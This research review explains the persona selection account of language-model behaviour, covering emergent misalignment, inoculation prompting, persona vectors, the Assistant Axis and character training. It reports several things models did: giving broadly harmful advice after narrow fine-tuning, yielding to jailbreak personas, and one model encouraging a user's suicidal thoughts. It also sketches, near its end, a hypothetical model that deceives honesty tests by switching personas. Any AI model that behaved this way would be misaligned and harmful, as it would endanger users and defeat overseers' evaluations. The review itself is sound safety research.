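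The account predicts that training a model to give a certain answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds then wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In another, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

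Some of the Assistant's traits come from stories about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock villain in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded such a goal. The result shows the model filling in an unspecified part of its character with a caricature of AI. It isn't evidence that Claude has a secret goal, because the opening words presupposed one.

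The network's abilities limit every character it can simulate. An author who believes water boils at 50°C cannot write a competent chemist. Similarly, models that were good at advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network simulating a character poorly, since few human characters would make them. This is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to refute, because humanlike behaviour supports it and any other behaviour can be explained as a failed simulation.

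It remains open whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals. On one view, the network is like an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask it could drop. On the opposite view, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss, in which heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model, which had not been post-trained, stayed close to 50% for each side. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This doesn't settle the question, because the network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network plays.

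### Narrow training that spreads

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model was found by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure or when the request presented the flawed code as teaching material.

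Bayes' rule shows how the persona account explains this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 98% of the weight to a helpful assistant and 2% to a malicious one. A helpful assistant slips a security flaw into a user's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50%. After a single flawed example, the weight on the malicious assistant is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.51

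The malicious assistant also does other harmful things, so the model's answers get worse on every subject. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this comparison too strong.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 other prompts. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, but those trained on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

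To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. The search had four steps:

1. They recorded the activity of 2.1 million features on the test prompts before and after the bad training.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and weakened the most effective ones in the retrained copies to see whether that reduced it.
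4. They read the texts that activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made GPT-4o write like a comic villain. Several others responded to sarcasm and satire. Few people who give bad advice about brakes also recommend robbing banks, so a model that learned only from real mechanics would be unlikely to connect the two. Fictional villains more often do both, which suggests that the model had learned a caricature of a bad person.

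The villain feature could serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, whereas misbehaviour first appeared in tests at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The misalignment was also easy to correct. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on 120 good health answers cut the rate to 0.5%.

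### Changing what an example implies

If a model learns from what an example implies about its author, developers can keep the example and change what it implies. Suppose the user had asked for insecure code, and the helpful and malicious assistants would both supply it 90% of the time. The weight on the malicious assistant would then stay at 2%.

Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers add a request for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then remove the request after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues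 similarly kept nearly all of the playfulness a model learned in training while removing nearly all of the brevity that came with it.

Tan and colleagues then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three sets of examples that caused emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that cheated on tests, and expressions of unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the model still learned the narrow behaviour, but the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. For insecure code, a similar-looking prompt that did not mention any flaw had no effect, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

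The result for unusual tastes is the most worrying for anyone who wants models to represent minorities. The answers expressing those tastes were harmless, and training on popular tastes did not have the same effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treated the odd answers as a sign of bad intent.

Inoculation does not erase the trait. A system prompt that only described how the model writes code could bring the misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem for inoculation and two other common remedies (mixing good examples into the training data and training on good examples afterwards). The models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained a cue linked to the original training. Such cues are hard to list in advance, so a developer could easily and wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

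### Directions for traits and for the Assistant

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues showed that traits such as evil and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the truth, correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. They called these directions persona vectors. The activity at each layer of a network is a long list of numbers. Researchers average it over responses that show the trait, do the same for responses that show the opposite, and subtract:

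persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor the vector during training to see whether new data is pushing the model towards the trait.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of these vectors in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published pretraining checkpoints. They found usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. But the directions changed during training, and the cosine similarity between the earliest and final vectors was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. Humour, which requires more skill with language than rudeness does, had barely emerged by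 the end. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotions from a base model's activity as accurately as from a post-trained model's. Both findings support the claim that the ingredients of the Assistant come from pretraining, though they don't show that post-training adds nothing.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the Assistant persona as a whole. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the models' internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a scale from characters such as ghosts and bards to professionals such as reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant was close to the professional end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average for the other roles. When they shifted the activity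 of two base models along this axis toward the Assistant, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists and consultants. Expert roles may change exam scores so little because they are already close to the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues did not compare exam scores.

Roles far from the Assistant can weaken its values. Without a role, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a set of harmful questions. With personas designed to break their safety training, they did so 65% to 89% of the time. But distance alone doesn't make a role dangerous. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon role led to more harmful answers.

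The models also drifted without any assigned role. They stayed close to the Assistant when a simulated user wanted help with code and moved away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis:

new activity = activity − axis × min(position − minimum, 0)

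With a minimum of 5, the formula adds 2 along the axis when the position is 3 and changes nothing when it is 7. In Qwen and Llama, this limit cut harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. None of those tests measured role-play, which the limit might also restrict.

### Writing a character down

Instead of correcting a persona afterwards, developers can specify one in advance. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a method for doing this and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, among them a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur. Training then had two stages:

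1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the small model answered them normally. Training taught the small model to prefer the answers in character.
2. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trained on them.

The second stage adds details that the statements leave out. For example, a relaxed version of Llama expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and generated eight guiding principles for itself.

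Maiya and colleagues studied a model's character by observing its choices, because asking the model about its character is a poor test. They offered it two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge then guessed which one it had chosen. After 25,000 responses, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the judge picked each one. The average correlation between three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so training on the same written character made different models behave more alike. The method could also distinguish similar characters. Models trained on a character devoted to humanity's flourishing became more concerned with ethics and less flattering, while those trained on a loving character became gentler and more contemplative.

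The trained characters also held up better than system prompts against attempts to make the model drop its role, with little or no loss of general ability. One weakness of the preference test is that GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge. If it portrays a loving assistant as a stereotype, it would teach that stereotype and then score it as a success. The method also trained the saboteur, so it can instil bad written values as well as good ones.

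### Learning from characters in stories

Models can also acquire traits from characters who are not assistants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other with everyday problems. In 100 of them, the person asking for help became rude and the helper responded with friendly but subtly harmful advice. In ordinary chats on new topics, the Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

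Preferences carried over to the model even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described the helper's body language as reluctant. Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after training on these stories.

The Assistant learned most from characters who resembled it. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. After training on both, the Assistant mainly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When a system prompt made it unhelpful, it learned more from the unhelpful characters. It also adopted the quirks and moral beliefs of characters from Yale or Cambridge more readily than those of otherwise identical characters from less prestigious universities. The default Assistant therefore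 seems to have something like a social position that nobody assigned to it.

These results complicate the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation to a school play, in which a child praised for playing a bully learns to act, not to bully. In the training data, the Assistant wrote stories at users' request, which is much like writing the play. Writing about a saboteur on request shows no wish to sabotage anyone, yet the trait spread. The model apparently learns about the Assistant from similar people as well as from the Assistant's own conduct. That still fits the idea that the Assistant consists of human characters, but it makes the effect of a training example harder to predict.

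### Starting in pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced the desired character while the model was still learning to predict text. A larger model followed a written set of values to write short first-person comments on pretraining documents. The researchers inserted these comments into about 10% of the documents, each after a marker that signals the assistant's voice. Harmful and harmless documents each made up half of this 10% by length. Some models were trained on the comments from the start of pretraining, some only in its final stage, some at both times and some never. All received the same post-training.

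In moral dilemmas not covered in training, models that saw the comments from the start put truthfulness and justice first, while the others put learning and creativity first. The models with early exposure also chose risky options less often than those that saw the comments only late. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so it is unclear whether size or the extra text widened the gap. Both models are very small by 2026 standards.

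Late exposure matched or beat early exposure at resisting attempts to break the safety training, so a test of refusals alone would not have shown the difference in values. The model's alignment also improved less when the post-training answers did not match the character.

### Rewards that weaken the role

Much of today's post-training rewards correct answers regardless of the persona used. Oh and colleagues tested the effect by training copies of one starting model in different ways. Their own method, PerMix-RLVR, adds a randomly chosen persona to each training question and rewards correct answers as usual. The table shows accuracy on a set of mathematics problems with the worst and best personas, and a role-play score that measures consistency with the persona.

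| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 2.53 |
| Rewards, no personas | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Rewards, random personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Ordinary reward training weakened role-play slightly, and imitating standard solutions weakened it much more. The problem may therefore lie in training without personas, whatever the method. Adding random personas improved role-play and raised the worst score by 7 points, but lowered the best persona's score by one point. This suggests that a model can learn to keep its abilities while changing its manner. Many simulations, however, need the model's abilities to change with the persona, since a model faithfully playing a kindergartener should not solve these problems.

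### Several sets of values instead of one average

Each of these methods gives a model one set of values, which someone has to choose. A common approach averages the preferences of many raters, but this can almost eliminate the answers a minority prefers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A standard reward model then scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.41/β), where β sets how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, it ends up giving A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time and B only 2%.

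In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could reflect differing views. It could present the range of reasonable views in one response. It could take on a particular viewpoint when a user asks for it, which is persona conditioning as a means of alignment. Or its answers could vary in the same proportions as a population's. They also present evidence that standard alignment methods may make the third harder to achieve.

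The newer survey experiments serve as tests of this proposal. Models exaggerated the differences between groups when given only labels, and came closer to real people when given interviews and survey answers. But matching people's answers is not enough if the model gives reasons they would reject.

Viewpoint conditioning is most likely to help when the people whose viewpoint is being represented supply the content. A religious community that wants an assistant for its members could write its own principles, including the points on which members disagree, and developers could train a character on them using Maiya and colleagues' method. Members from different parts of the community could then compare the model's answers to new questions with other members' answers, without knowing which were which. They should also be able to revise the principles and have the developers retrain the model.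 Standpoint theory supports this approach because the model only has to convey what the members have worked out themselves.

When a persona is given only as a label, the model fills in the rest. "Answer as a devout believer" could produce a solemn tone, hostility to science or the distorted group portrayals found in identity personas, none of which the community asked for. Training can make this worse than prompting does, because the additions persist and spread to other subjects. The recorder solo example shows that training on even harmless but unusual opinions can cause bad behaviour. Developers who train a model on a minority's views should therefore also test it on unrelated subjects and compare it with a model trained on the same number of mainstream views.

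### The case against relying on personas

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the idea of an evil persona explains less than it seems to. Before the harmful training, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the training examples. After the training, prompts closer to the examples drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. This counts against the model having become evil in general, which should have made its answers harmful at any distance.

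They then compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models given an evil persona by prompt.

| Source of the misbehaviour | Average correlation with distance | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| System prompt to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 |

Changing only the format of the examples, from advice to code or from code to advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. Misalignment had no single internal direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

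These results count strongly against the idea that bad training switches a model to one evil character in every situation. They are weaker evidence against persona selection in general, because a model can weight personas differently depending on the question. It may have learned a character who gives bad advice mainly when someone asks for advice. But the more the persona can vary with the question, the less the theory predicts beyond what we could already predict from the question's similarity to the training data.

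In practice, a persona also controls a model only loosely, since users can talk the model out of it and long conversations can weaken it. The safety persona that made small models refuse more often still let them answer many harmful requests. Marks and colleagues themselves expect that much more post-training could give networks goals outside any persona, though they saw no sign of this during 2025. An agent with access to a company's files therefore needs limits that hold whatever persona it adopts, such as permissions that prevent it from deleting backups.

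Studying the Assistant's character may also miss deception by the system as a whole. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, and it could learn to do this by switching to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know the results and Alice never gets the question, so a test of either character's honesty would find nothing wrong. To catch the deception, a developer would have to approach the same facts in many ways and notice that the model sometimes knows them.
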